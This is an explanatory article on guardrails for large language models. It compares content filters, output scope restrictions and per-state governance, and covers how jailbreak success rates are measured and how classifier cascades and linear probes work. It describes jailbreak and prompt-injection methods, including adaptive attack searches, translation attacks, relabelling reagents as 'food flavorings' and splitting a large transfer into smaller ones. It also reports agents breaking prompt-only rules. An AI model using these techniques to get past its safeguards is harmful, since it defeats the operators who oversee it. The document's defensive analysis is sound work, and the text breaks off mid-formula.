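# Guardrails for large language models: content filtering, output scope restriction and per-state governance

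## What a guardrail is and what a jailbreak does to it

A guardrail is a mechanism around a deployed large language model that blocks, replaces or limits what the model outputs or does. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text in response to a prompt. Companies use these models in chatbots, coding assistants and customer service, where they sometimes produce output the operator does not want, such as instructions for a weapon or another customer's address. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets the system to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

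*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes guardrails as external defenses that monitor and control a model's interactions without altering its weights, the numbers set during training. Some guardrails check each output separately, some allow only certain kinds of output, and some change what they allow as the situation changes.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks its support assistant to cancel order 123. The shop's software first combines the message with a system prompt, in which the developer tells the model what its job is and what to decline. The software may also add earlier turns of the conversation or documents it has looked up, such as the shop's rules on returns.

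An input check can read the customer's message before the model runs. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, gives an example for a customer support assistant. A second model checks whether each message is a request for help with math homework, and if it is, the run stops. A developer can make the main model wait for the result or run both models at once, which is faster, but then the main model may already have begun work before the check stops the run.

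The model then generates either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request that the application run a function with given arguments (here, a cancellation function and the number 123). The model cannot cancel anything by itself. In the sequence that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, the application sends the model the prompt and a list of available tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the code and passes back the result, and the model writes its reply or makes another call. A guardrail can therefore intervene after the model proposes an action and before the application carries it out. In the guide's cancellation example, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call, then resumes from the same point.

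Last, an output check can read the reply before the customer sees it and pass it, remove parts of it, or replace it with a stock refusal. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a widely known guardrail library, lists five places for checks: the input, the retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, the tool calls and the output. Input and output checks are the most common. Wang and colleagues also include guardrails that work on the model's internal activity during generation.

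A check covers only the point where the developer put it. Some systems are chains of agents, models that plan, use tools and hand work to one another. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in such a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer, so a tool call made in the middle, such as one that cancels an order, passes through neither. OpenAI's guide recommends putting validation next to the tool. In experiments on agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a defense could suppress the unsafe final reply while the planning, memory or tool use behind it stayed unsafe.

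### Learned refusals and added guardrails

Many refusals involve no guardrail, because developers train models to decline certain requests. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a model should follow the instructions of users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe form of answer. A trained refusal is a tendency of the model, and rewording the request may avoid it. A guardrail is separate software that can block an answer the model would otherwise give.

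Anthropic guards Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026, in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained the model to decline dangerous requests and also runs classifiers alongside it. These are smaller AI systems that watch for potentially harmful cybersecurity tasks and block the response. After a block, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

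Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and announced that he had jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that he had only coaxed the model into continuing past its conversational refusals and had not affected the independent classifiers. The company added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only publicly available information. Although this is the company's account of its own product, it is right that getting past the model's refusals does not by itself get a forbidden answer past the filter.

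### Verdicts and errors

A guardrail has a policy, which is the rule it is supposed to enforce, and a mechanism for enforcing it. For example, the policy might be that the assistant must never reveal one customer's data to another. A sensible policy can have a poor mechanism. In a content filter, the mechanism is often a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, here forbidden and harmless. It usually gives each text a score, say from 0 to 1, that rises with the apparent likelihood that the text is forbidden. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it.

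Such a filter can block something harmless, which is a false positive, or let through something forbidden, which is a false negative. The table gives invented figures for a filter that checks 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them forbidden, at two threshold settings.

| | Blocked at 0.5 | Let through at 0.5 | Blocked at 0.2 | Let through at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 forbidden exchanges | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 98 | 2 (false negatives) |
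| 9,900 harmless exchanges | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter blocks. It is 1% (99 of 9,900) at the higher threshold and 5% at the lower one. Lowering the threshold cuts the misses from ten to two but blocks almost 400 more harmless exchanges. Because harmless exchanges are so much more common than harmful ones, even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocks are mistaken, as they are at the higher threshold (99 of 189).

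An operator sets a classifier's threshold by deciding whether it is worse to block harmless requests or to let harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger than in any earlier launch. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

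### What counts as a jailbreak

Wang and colleagues give a formal definition. An attacker with a harmful goal G sends a prompt P, and the model returns a response R. Judge(R, G) is true if the response meets the harmful goal. Assess(X) is the guardrail's verdict, allow or block, on whatever it inspects, which may be the prompt, the response or the model's internal activity. The jailbreak succeeds if and only if

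Assess(X) = allow **and** Judge(R, G) = true.

If the system checks both the prompt and the response, an attack succeeds only if both checks return "allow". It can fail because a filter blocks it, the model refuses, or the answer is useless. Attackers can choose any prompt, and Wang and colleagues describe them as searching for the one most likely to produce a harmful response. A system's good behavior on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under attack.

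The definition leaves open what belongs in G, and that may be all that is in dispute. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Two weeks later, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the exact severity as contested. On June 30, Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. The formula's first condition held, because the classifiers had allowed something that Anthropic meant them to block. Whether the second held depends on whether it counts as harm to obtain what other public models would also have supplied.

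A narrow jailbreak works on one or a few forbidden requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all of them in some domain. An early universal jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", a passage of text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. The difference matters a lot to an attacker whose plan has many steps, since a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them.

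There is no agreed cutoff for calling a jailbreak "universal". *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test of an early Anthropic filter in which participants had to get answers to all ten forbidden queries with one jailbreak, and none did. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) requires success on at least a set fraction of the requests in a domain. CNAS uses the word for techniques that work across many requests, even in unrelated domains. A report that a system has "no universal jailbreak" should therefore say which definition it uses. Breadth is also only one part of severity. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks also scores how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort is needed to turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone could obtain it.

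Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the defense. A fixed attack uses prompts written in advance, often against a different model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the prompts to suit the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form in which the attacker repeatedly tries candidate prompts, scores the system's responses and uses the scores to produce better candidates. A person or a program can run this search, and some versions need only the system's visible replies. The paper's adaptive attacks were tested on 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

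Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the design of the defense and has plenty of computing power. This is the usual assumption in computer security, and it is suited to testing whether a defense can be broken, but not to estimating how many of an operator's users would have the skill and patience to break it.

Prompt injection is a different attack, although it often uses similar tricks. In a jailbreak the user works against the intentions of the system's designer, whereas in a prompt injection a third party works against the user by hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. If the support assistant reads a product review that contains a hidden instruction to send customer records to an outside address, the victim is the customer using the assistant. The categories can overlap, but Mia and colleagues count a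 prompt injection as a jailbreak only when it gets around an explicit safety policy, not when it merely redirects a task the system was allowed to do. An input check that covers only the user's message will miss both kinds of injection, because the instructions are in other material.

### Reading an attack success rate

The usual measure of a defense is its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get a forbidden result past every safeguard tested. The rate depends on the defense, how many tries the attacker had, and who or what decided whether a try had worked.

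Many studies count a forbidden request as a success if any one of several attempts at it worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, even though the defense is as strong on the ninetieth attempt as on the first. An adaptive attacker may do better than the formula predicts, because his later attempts draw on what he learned from earlier ones.

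Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this confusion in published research. One well-known comparison had reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 responses per request and the older one had only one. They then sent a set of harmful requests to a small open model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model, with a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88%.

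The number of tries each attack gets can change which one ranks higher. In tests on another small model, Nguyen and colleagues first measured success rates of 64% for an attack that keeps rewriting the request and 32% for one that wraps the request in layers of fiction. When they gave the rewriting attack fewer tries and the fiction attack more, the rates became 16% and 66%. Shared test sets do not fix this, as *Fair ASR* (2026) points out, because many evaluations still run each attack with its original search settings. One remedy is to report the result as a cost, as *AI Security Leaderboard* does by estimating how many dollars an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak. Where no candidate qualified, it gives a lower bound, in some cases $14,200 at 95% confidence.

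The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends as much on the judge as on the budget. Researchers use a program to judge responses because there are thousands, too many to read by hand, and a crude program will count almost any response as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% with a judge that checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the three models tested, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English. The researchers had not checked the stricter judge against independent human labels, so the true rate may differ from 2.7%, but the translations show that 96.0% is far too high.

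A judge can also distort a comparison while being equally accurate on both sides of it. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge recognizes) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues take two systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On system A, the judge recognizes 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On system B, it recognizes 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. System B looks less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge. Failed attacks counted as successes are the judge's false positives, which are separate from the guardrail's. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports them for each judge it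 tests because they inflate the measured attack success rate.

A low attack success rate doesn't show that the guardrail worked, since the model may have refused most of the requests without it. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the share of attacks that get past the guardrail alone, and Mia and colleagues argue that the key figure is the improvement over the undefended model.

Each of these numbers should also be reported with the false positive rate, because a filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero. The early filter that withstood Anthropic's ten-query test refused too many harmless queries and used a great deal of computing power, and the company had to reduce both before the system was practical to deploy.

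## The three kinds of guardrail defined and told apart

The filters described so far look for forbidden text and let everything else through. A developer can instead list what an assistant may do and have it refuse the rest, or use a list that changes during the session. Of the names for these designs, only "content filter" is settled. "Output scope restriction" and "per-state governance" are working names, and researchers use various other terms. "State" here means the condition of a system. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, by Yunis, Huo and colleagues, describes models that should reject any request outside their purpose, such as a request for a poem. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes "functional boundaries" for customer-facing agents. The nearest published name for per-state governance is "stateful governance", from Peng's *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*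 (2026).

Take an airline's support assistant, which answers questions about bookings and can issue refunds through a tool call.

### Definitions

A content filter is a function F(u, w) that takes a prompt u and an output w and returns "pass" or "block". It is meant to enforce a policy, which *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines as a set B of forbidden outputs. A perfect filter would block w exactly when w is in B. For the airline, B might contain insults, advice on getting a weapon through security, and other passengers' personal data. Anything outside B should pass, even if it is unrelated to flights.

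An output scope restriction starts from a set K of permitted kinds of output. If kind(u, w) is the kind to which the output w belongs, given the prompt u, then

w passes if and only if kind(u, w) is in K.

The airline's K would include answers about bookings and calls to the refund tool. It would also have to include greetings, clarifying questions and the refusal message, which are easy to forget because people don't usually think of them as tasks. Some scope restrictions check a finished request or reply. Others constrain the model during generation so that it can produce only permitted outputs.

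Per-state governance needs more machinery. It has a set of states, one of which is the starting state s₀. It has a transition rule δ(s, e), which gives the next state when an event e happens in state s. And for each state s it has a permitted set P(s). An output or action a passes in state s if and only if a is in P(s). The airline might use these states:

| State | What the assistant may do | What changes the state |
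|---|---|---|
| Unidentified (start) | Answer general questions; ask the passenger to log in | A successful login leads to "identified" |
| Identified | Also discuss this passenger's bookings and propose a refund | The passenger's confirmation, for a refundable ticket, leads to "confirmed" |
| Confirmed | Also issue that one refund | The refund leads back to "identified" |

Because the session returns to "identified" after a refund, a second refund needs a second confirmation.

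If there is only one state, s₀, then δ(s₀, e) = s₀ for every event e, and the permitted set P(s₀) never changes. Fixed output scope restrictions and content filters are both per-state governance with one state. For a scope restriction, P(s₀) contains exactly the outputs whose kind is in K. For a content filter, it contains every output outside B.

A filter and a scope restriction differ in which set of outputs the designer specifies, the forbidden or the permitted. Either set fixes the other, so both kinds of guardrail can implement the same function from outputs to verdicts. But the choice of which set to specify determines what happens to an output the designer never thought of.

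### Three requests to the airline

One passenger asks the assistant to write an insulting message to the cabin crew. Another asks for a poem about the sea. Someone who has not logged in asks for a refund on a booking.

| Request | Content filter | Output scope restriction | Per-state governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting message | Blocks it, because the forbidden set includes insults | Refuses it, because it is not an answer about a booking | Refuses it in every state |
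| Poem | Passes it | Refuses it | Refuses it in every state |
| Refund, person not identified | Passes it | Passes it, because refunds are a permitted kind | Refuses it until the person has logged in and confirmed |

The poem is harmless, so a filter that lets it through is working correctly. The airline may still not want to pay for the poem or see it shared online under the company's name.

The refund is more serious. It is wrong because the person requesting it has not been identified in the session. The wording of the request and the tool call is unobjectionable, and the same words from an identified passenger should succeed. The airline could add refunds to unidentified people to its forbidden set, but the filter would then have to determine from the conversation alone whether the person is who he claims to be.

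A system with a narrow scope still needs a content filter. A reply that gives the right departure time but insults the passenger is on topic for a booking system, so a guardrail that sorts outputs only by topic will pass it, however many states it has.

### Default, state and enforcement

These definitions involve two choices: whether to let unmentioned things through, and whether the verdict depends on state. They leave a third choice open, which is whether a trained model or ordinary program code applies the rule. It is easy to run the choices together, for instance by assuming that anything with a list of permitted topics must be a hard limit. Most combinations are possible:

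| Guardrail | Something no rule mentions | Depends on state? | Who or what applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned phrases | Passes | No | Program code |
| Classifier for harmful text | Passes | No | Trained model |
| Model that checks whether a request is on topic | Refused | No | Trained model |
| Menu of prewritten replies | Refused | No | Program code |
| Monthly limit on refunds, with no other rule | Passes | Yes | Program code |
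| Refund tool locked until login and confirmation, other tools off | Refused | Yes | Program code |

Suppose the airline gives its assistant a new tool for seat upgrades and nobody updates the guardrail. Under default allow, the assistant can hand out upgrades at once, while under default deny it can't until someone adds upgrades to the list. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a default-deny system that checks each tool call an agent proposes. A call must have a rule that permits it, meet every requirement that applies and violate no prohibition. In tests against simulated attacks, 13% of the calls the system stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Default deny stopped these calls without anyone writing a rule about what each command might do, but it would also stop legitimate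 uses of the same tools.

The designer also has to choose what happens when the check gives no clear answer, and this can undo the original choice. In OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the developer describes the permitted topics in ordinary language (for example, order status, returns and shipping). A model then judges each request, and the check trips only if the model's confidence that the request is off topic reaches a threshold, set at 0.7 in the example. The policy is default deny, but a request judged off topic with a confidence of 0.6 goes through. LEANGUARD instead denies the call if a rule depends on the status of an order and that information is missing or malformed.

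Whether a rule needs state depends on what it refers to. Peng contrasts a rule that denies any transfer above 10 credits with one that denies a transfer if it would take the team's spending over its limit for the last 24 hours. The first can be checked from the request alone, but the second also requires a record of earlier transfers, so the same request can be acceptable in the morning and unacceptable in the afternoon. As this example shows, the states can be all the possible values of a running total, not only a handful of named steps.

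An attacker can get past a guardrail that keeps no such record by splitting one forbidden act into several permitted ones. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes a banking agent that could replace one transfer of $30,000, which would raise an alarm, with three of $9,999. A check that looks at each transfer separately would allow all three.

Peng's term "stateful" is narrower than "per-state". Peng calls a rule stateless if it depends only on what comes with the request, including the requester's authenticated identity. A rule that checks only whether the passenger has logged in could therefore be stateless in Peng's sense, but it counts as per-state governance under the definition above because the login is a recorded event that changes what the assistant may do.

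*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) divides guardrails by how they enforce rules into "neural" ones, which rely on a trained model's judgment, and "symbolic" ones, which apply explicit rules in ordinary code. Hong and colleagues argue that a neural guardrail can make a violation less likely but can never rule it out, and that a company whose agent might leak a patient database needs to rule some violations out. They found that code could enforce 74% of the requirements in three sets of test tasks for agents, which answers part of the objection that many rules are too vague for code. Of those enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call. All three sets concern agents with a fixed job and a fixed set of tools, where rules are easiest to write down, so the share for a general-purpose assistant is probably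 much lower. Even at the airline, no simple check could enforce a rule against insulting passengers, because it would have to recognize an insult.

Enforcement by code doesn't make the rule a good one. As McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, concedes while arguing for this kind of enforcement, a system with a bad policy will carry out the bad policy faithfully. (McCann works for a company, Mashin, that is active in this area.)

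A single guardrail can also use both methods. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model decides at each turn whether the agent has satisfied each step of a workflow, citing its evidence, and ordinary code then stores the result as the current state. The storage is mechanical, but a learned model decides the transitions, so if someone misleads the model about a step, the code will record the wrong state. Per-state governance therefore raises two separate questions, how the system decides that the state has changed and how it enforces the permitted set.

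### Hard cases

**A topic rule in the system prompt.** An airline's system prompt might tell the assistant to discuss only bookings. This rule sets the same policy as an output scope restriction, but no separate mechanism enforces it, so compliance depends on the model. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish guardrails from defenses that work through the prompt, and Peng points out that telling an agent in its prompt to respect a budget cannot create a boundary around its spending. The airline would have a guardrail if it added a second model to check each request against the same rule.

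The distinction matters in practice. Hong and colleagues found that agents given certain rules only in their prompts broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks, although code could have enforced all of them. In one case, an airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken. Better models follow instructions better. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 on one of the test sets cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. In November 2026, Sankar and colleagues reported that, on a version of the same test, a judge model found a forbidden action in 9.7% of runs by five small open models without a guardrail. The models and the judging differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but even 9.7% would be far too high for an airline that handles thousands of refunds.

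The same problem arises with state. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares ways of using a record of which steps in a task are complete, including putting it in the agent's prompt as a checklist and using a gate to refuse any action the record does not allow. The checklist was not enough for either open model tested, however small the task. Reasoning before each turn fixed this only for a frontier model. The checklist version has states and transitions but no enforced permitted set, so it is not per-state governance.

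**A filter that reads the whole conversation**, which Wang and colleagues call session-level, is still a content filter. In the notation above, u is the entire conversation instead of the latest message, so the verdict on a reply can depend on what came before it. This looks like dependence on state, but the filter keeps no record of its own and applies the same rule each time, with a forbidden set that never changes.

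This line is partly a convention, since one could equally call the conversation the state. Amer and colleagues similarly treat history as state when they define a monitor, a program that watches attempted actions and can stop each one before it happens. Their monitor's state is the full sequence of earlier actions, which it uses to decide about the next one.

Who can write to the record matters more. A passenger can type that a colleague has already verified his identity, and a filter that reads the conversation has to determine whether this is true. LEANGUARD takes its facts from the company's database and its own log of earlier events, so a claim of approval in the conversation does not satisfy a rule that requires approval. A record that the user cannot write to is a trusted state.

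**A required format with one free-text field.** Suppose the airline makes every output a form with three fields: an action from a list of four, one of 300 flight numbers, and a note to the passenger of up to 200 characters. The software rejects anything that does not fit. This is an output scope restriction, but it restricts the note far less than the other two fields. The action and flight number allow 4 × 300 = 1,200 combinations. Even with an alphabet of only 30 characters, the note alone allows 30²⁰⁰ texts of full length, or about 10²⁹⁵, including short poems and insults.

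Such a guardrail is best described field by field. The format strictly limits what the assistant can do to a flight, but it limits only the length of what the assistant can say. The airline could run a content filter on the note to the passenger, but the note would then be only as safe as that filter.

### How published taxonomies sort guardrails

Wang and colleagues classify guardrails along six dimensions: the stage at which the guardrail intervenes; the technique (fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model); the granularity (whether it examines single words, whole texts or whole sessions); whether it alters the input; whether it needs access to the model's internals; and whether it explains its decisions. The technique dimension is close to the distinction between learned and mechanical enforcement. No dimension covers the default or whether the permitted set changes. Wang and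 colleagues use "dynamic" for a defense that rewrites or scrambles the prompt to break an attack, not for one whose permissions change.

The omissions make sense because the survey covers guardrails against jailbreaks, and a jailbreak by definition succeeds only if the output is harmful. A harmless poem from an airline's assistant would therefore not count as a guardrail failure. A refund to the wrong person is also hard to fit under this definition, because its harm does not show in the text.

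François and colleagues report on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco in November 2024. They sort content safety filters by type of software. "Safeguard LLMs" are language models trained to recognize harmful text. "Programmable guardrails" let a developer write constraints, such as a pattern that the output must match or a topic to avoid. The remaining category covers other machine-learning tools, such as detectors of personal data. (The appendix swaps the definitions of safeguard LLMs and programmable guardrails, but the main comparison of products has them right.) Programmable guardrails include both scope restrictions and filters, since forcing the model to choose among fixed options is default deny and blocking one topic is default allow. François and colleagues also call for agent safeguards that track state and look at sequences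 of actions, and for research beyond filters that only prevent specific outputs.

Three taxonomies classify NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails differently. François and colleagues class it as programmable and note that its special language controls conversations over several turns. Wang and colleagues class it as based on a language model and do not mark it as session-level. Hong and colleagues put it with the neural guardrails because running its rules involves a model's judgment. Each classification is defensible, but an airline could not use any of them to determine whether its own configuration would refuse the poem or hold back the refund, because that depends on what the developer writes in it.

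Later surveys have paid more attention to agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) divides guardrails into input and output guardrails, and then by mechanism. It counts tool calls as outputs, and checks on where retrieved data came from as input guardrails. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) reserve the word "guardrail" for tools that screen content. They classify systems that decide whether a particular action may go ahead as "access control", and tools that check traffic between an agent and its tools as "agent gateways". Much of the research on per-state governance appears under those two headings, so a search for "guardrails" can miss it.

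Toyoda and colleagues also examine which actions reach the check at all, which the definitions of the three kinds leave out. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a direct network connection or a background process that keeps running after the call that started it. By their analysis, five of the 15 bypass every arrangement they consider except enforcement in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files and the network. Their experiments tested only four of the paths, so most of this rests on analysis of the designs. But if the airline's assistant can run its own programs, a locked refund tool protects refunds only if no other path leads to the payment system.

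## How content filters decide what to block

The simplest content filters compare characters. The most elaborate use a second language model to read the exchange, or examine the internal activity of the model they guard. Filters that use more information usually need more computation, and much of the engineering aims to reduce it.

### Phrase lists, classifiers and judges

The simplest filters check whether a text contains any phrase on a list. A pattern covers a whole family of strings, such as any run of 16 digits, and a checksum can then rule out most numbers that are not payment card numbers. These checks need no model and take a tiny fraction of a second. They suit text with a fixed form, such as card numbers or the name of an unannounced product, but they cannot take account of meaning. A list that includes "kill" will block a programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process, and it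 will miss a threat in another language.

A trained moderation classifier learns from labeled examples instead. It reads a prompt or a reply and outputs a score, sometimes one for each category of harm. Many of these classifiers are versions of BERT, a small language model that turns a passage into numbers rather than writing text. Classifiers are fast; in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) measured about 0.07 seconds per check for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and 0.26 to 0.28 seconds for OpenAI's Moderation API. Some guardrails read only a limited length, such as 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they never process the rest of a longer prompt.

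The most flexible method is to give a general-purpose language model a written policy and ask it whether content violates that policy. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the instructions, without training anything. Kuamr and colleagues tried three kinds of prompts. A short prompt listed ten categories of violation and asked for a 0 or a 1. A detailed prompt defined each category and also asked for a confidence score. A reasoning prompt made the model write out an analysis before deciding. Depending on the model, a check took 0.4 to 2.2 seconds with the short prompt and 1.8 to 8.9 seconds with the reasoning prompt.

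The developers of GOV.UK Chat, a British government assistant, decided in July 2024 to use a model as a judge of its answers, after testers provoked answers that the team did not think it could prevent by changing the prompt. *Output guardrails* (2024), their record of the decision, compares three designs. A separate model call for each rule would be transparent and flexible, but slow and expensive. A single call covering all the rules would be cheaper, but the complicated prompt might fail. A specially trained model might be more accurate, but it would need many examples and later retraining. With a pilot approaching, the team chose a single call to GPT-4o after each answer. They were willing to accept some misses in a closed pilot, and planned to watch the false positive rate closely.

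### The trade-off between security and usability

Kuamr and colleagues compared 22 configurations of classifiers and judges on five sets of harmless prompts and five sets of attacks. Some of the harmless prompts, from fields such as medicine and law, resemble harmful ones. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail flags):

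F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The researchers also computed F1 for the harmless class and weighted the two F1 scores by the number of examples in each class, so a higher score is better on every test set. The table shows some of the results.

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Harmless role-play prompts | Jailbreaks | Long jailbreaks | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
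| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.162 | 0.773 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 0.962 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.541 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short prompt | 0.873 | 0.990 | 0.906 | 0.546 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning prompt | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.895 | 0.769 | 8.6 |

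Azure's product blocked almost no harmless prompts but missed most of the ordinary jailbreaks. Bedrock caught far more of them but did badly on role-play prompts, with an F1 of 0.112. If all of those prompts were harmless, it let through only about 6% of them. Many jailbreaks also use role-play, which may explain the error. For GPT-4o, the detailed prompt raised the score on jailbreaks by nine points and lowered it by about one point on harmless prompts that look harmful.

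Kumar and colleagues conclude that any gain in security must reduce usability. This is generally true when an operator makes a particular filter stricter, but it doesn't hold between filters, because a better filter can make fewer errors of both kinds. With the reasoning prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Mistral Large on all ten test sets and was slightly faster. The judges in this study are now several generations old, and the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose own products were among the best performers, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the trade-off than as a ranking.

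### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine the written policy of a judge with the speed of a trained classifier. The policy, called a constitution, is a list of rules in ordinary language for what content is forbidden and what is permitted. In Anthropic's example for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, the classifier tends to block anything that mentions the subject.

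The training examples come from the rules in several steps:

1. A language model with no training in refusal writes questions that cover all the categories, and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
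4. A model that has read descriptions of jailbreaking techniques invents further attacks.
5. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless material from outside contractors to keep false positives down.

The company then fine-tunes a language model by continuing its training on these examples. When a new threat appears, the company can amend the constitution and generate new data without waiting for people to label real conversations.

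The original system, from January 2025, used an input classifier to judge the prompt and an output classifier to judge the reply as the model wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply as soon as the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore read the reply as it appeared, without waiting for a final check. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

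### Judging the reply together with the prompt

An output classifier that reads only the reply can miss harm that depends on the prompt. For example, testers got the guarded model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked like a recipe. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the model produces them, each time with the whole conversation as context. According to Anthropic's follow-up paper, the change required no new training method, because the existing input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges.

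The change roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses. It also increased the computation the filter needed by 50%, because every reply now went through a fairly large model instead of a smaller one.

### Using a cheap check to screen for an expensive one

Most exchanges are plainly harmless and do not need a compute-intensive check. Anthropic's next version was a cascade, in which a small classifier screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Because the small classifier did not block anything itself, it could raise many false alarms without users noticing.

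The small classifier used about a third as much computation per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The cascade and other improvements cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier had needed, although much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation (0.33 of 0.43), so the next step was to find a lighter check to run on every exchange.

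### Linear probes on the model's activations

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a large set of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. The model computes them anyway, and a linear probe is a very small classifier that reuses them. Let ψₜ be the list of activations at token t. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

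zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b.

Here W is the list of weights. The probe then turns the raw score zₜ into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities. Anthropic calculates that a probe on all layers of an open Google model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

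A single odd token can produce a very high score, and because one flag stops the reply, the probe needs some protection against these spikes. During training, Anthropic averages the raw scores over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with M = 16 (the subscript m is the same number).

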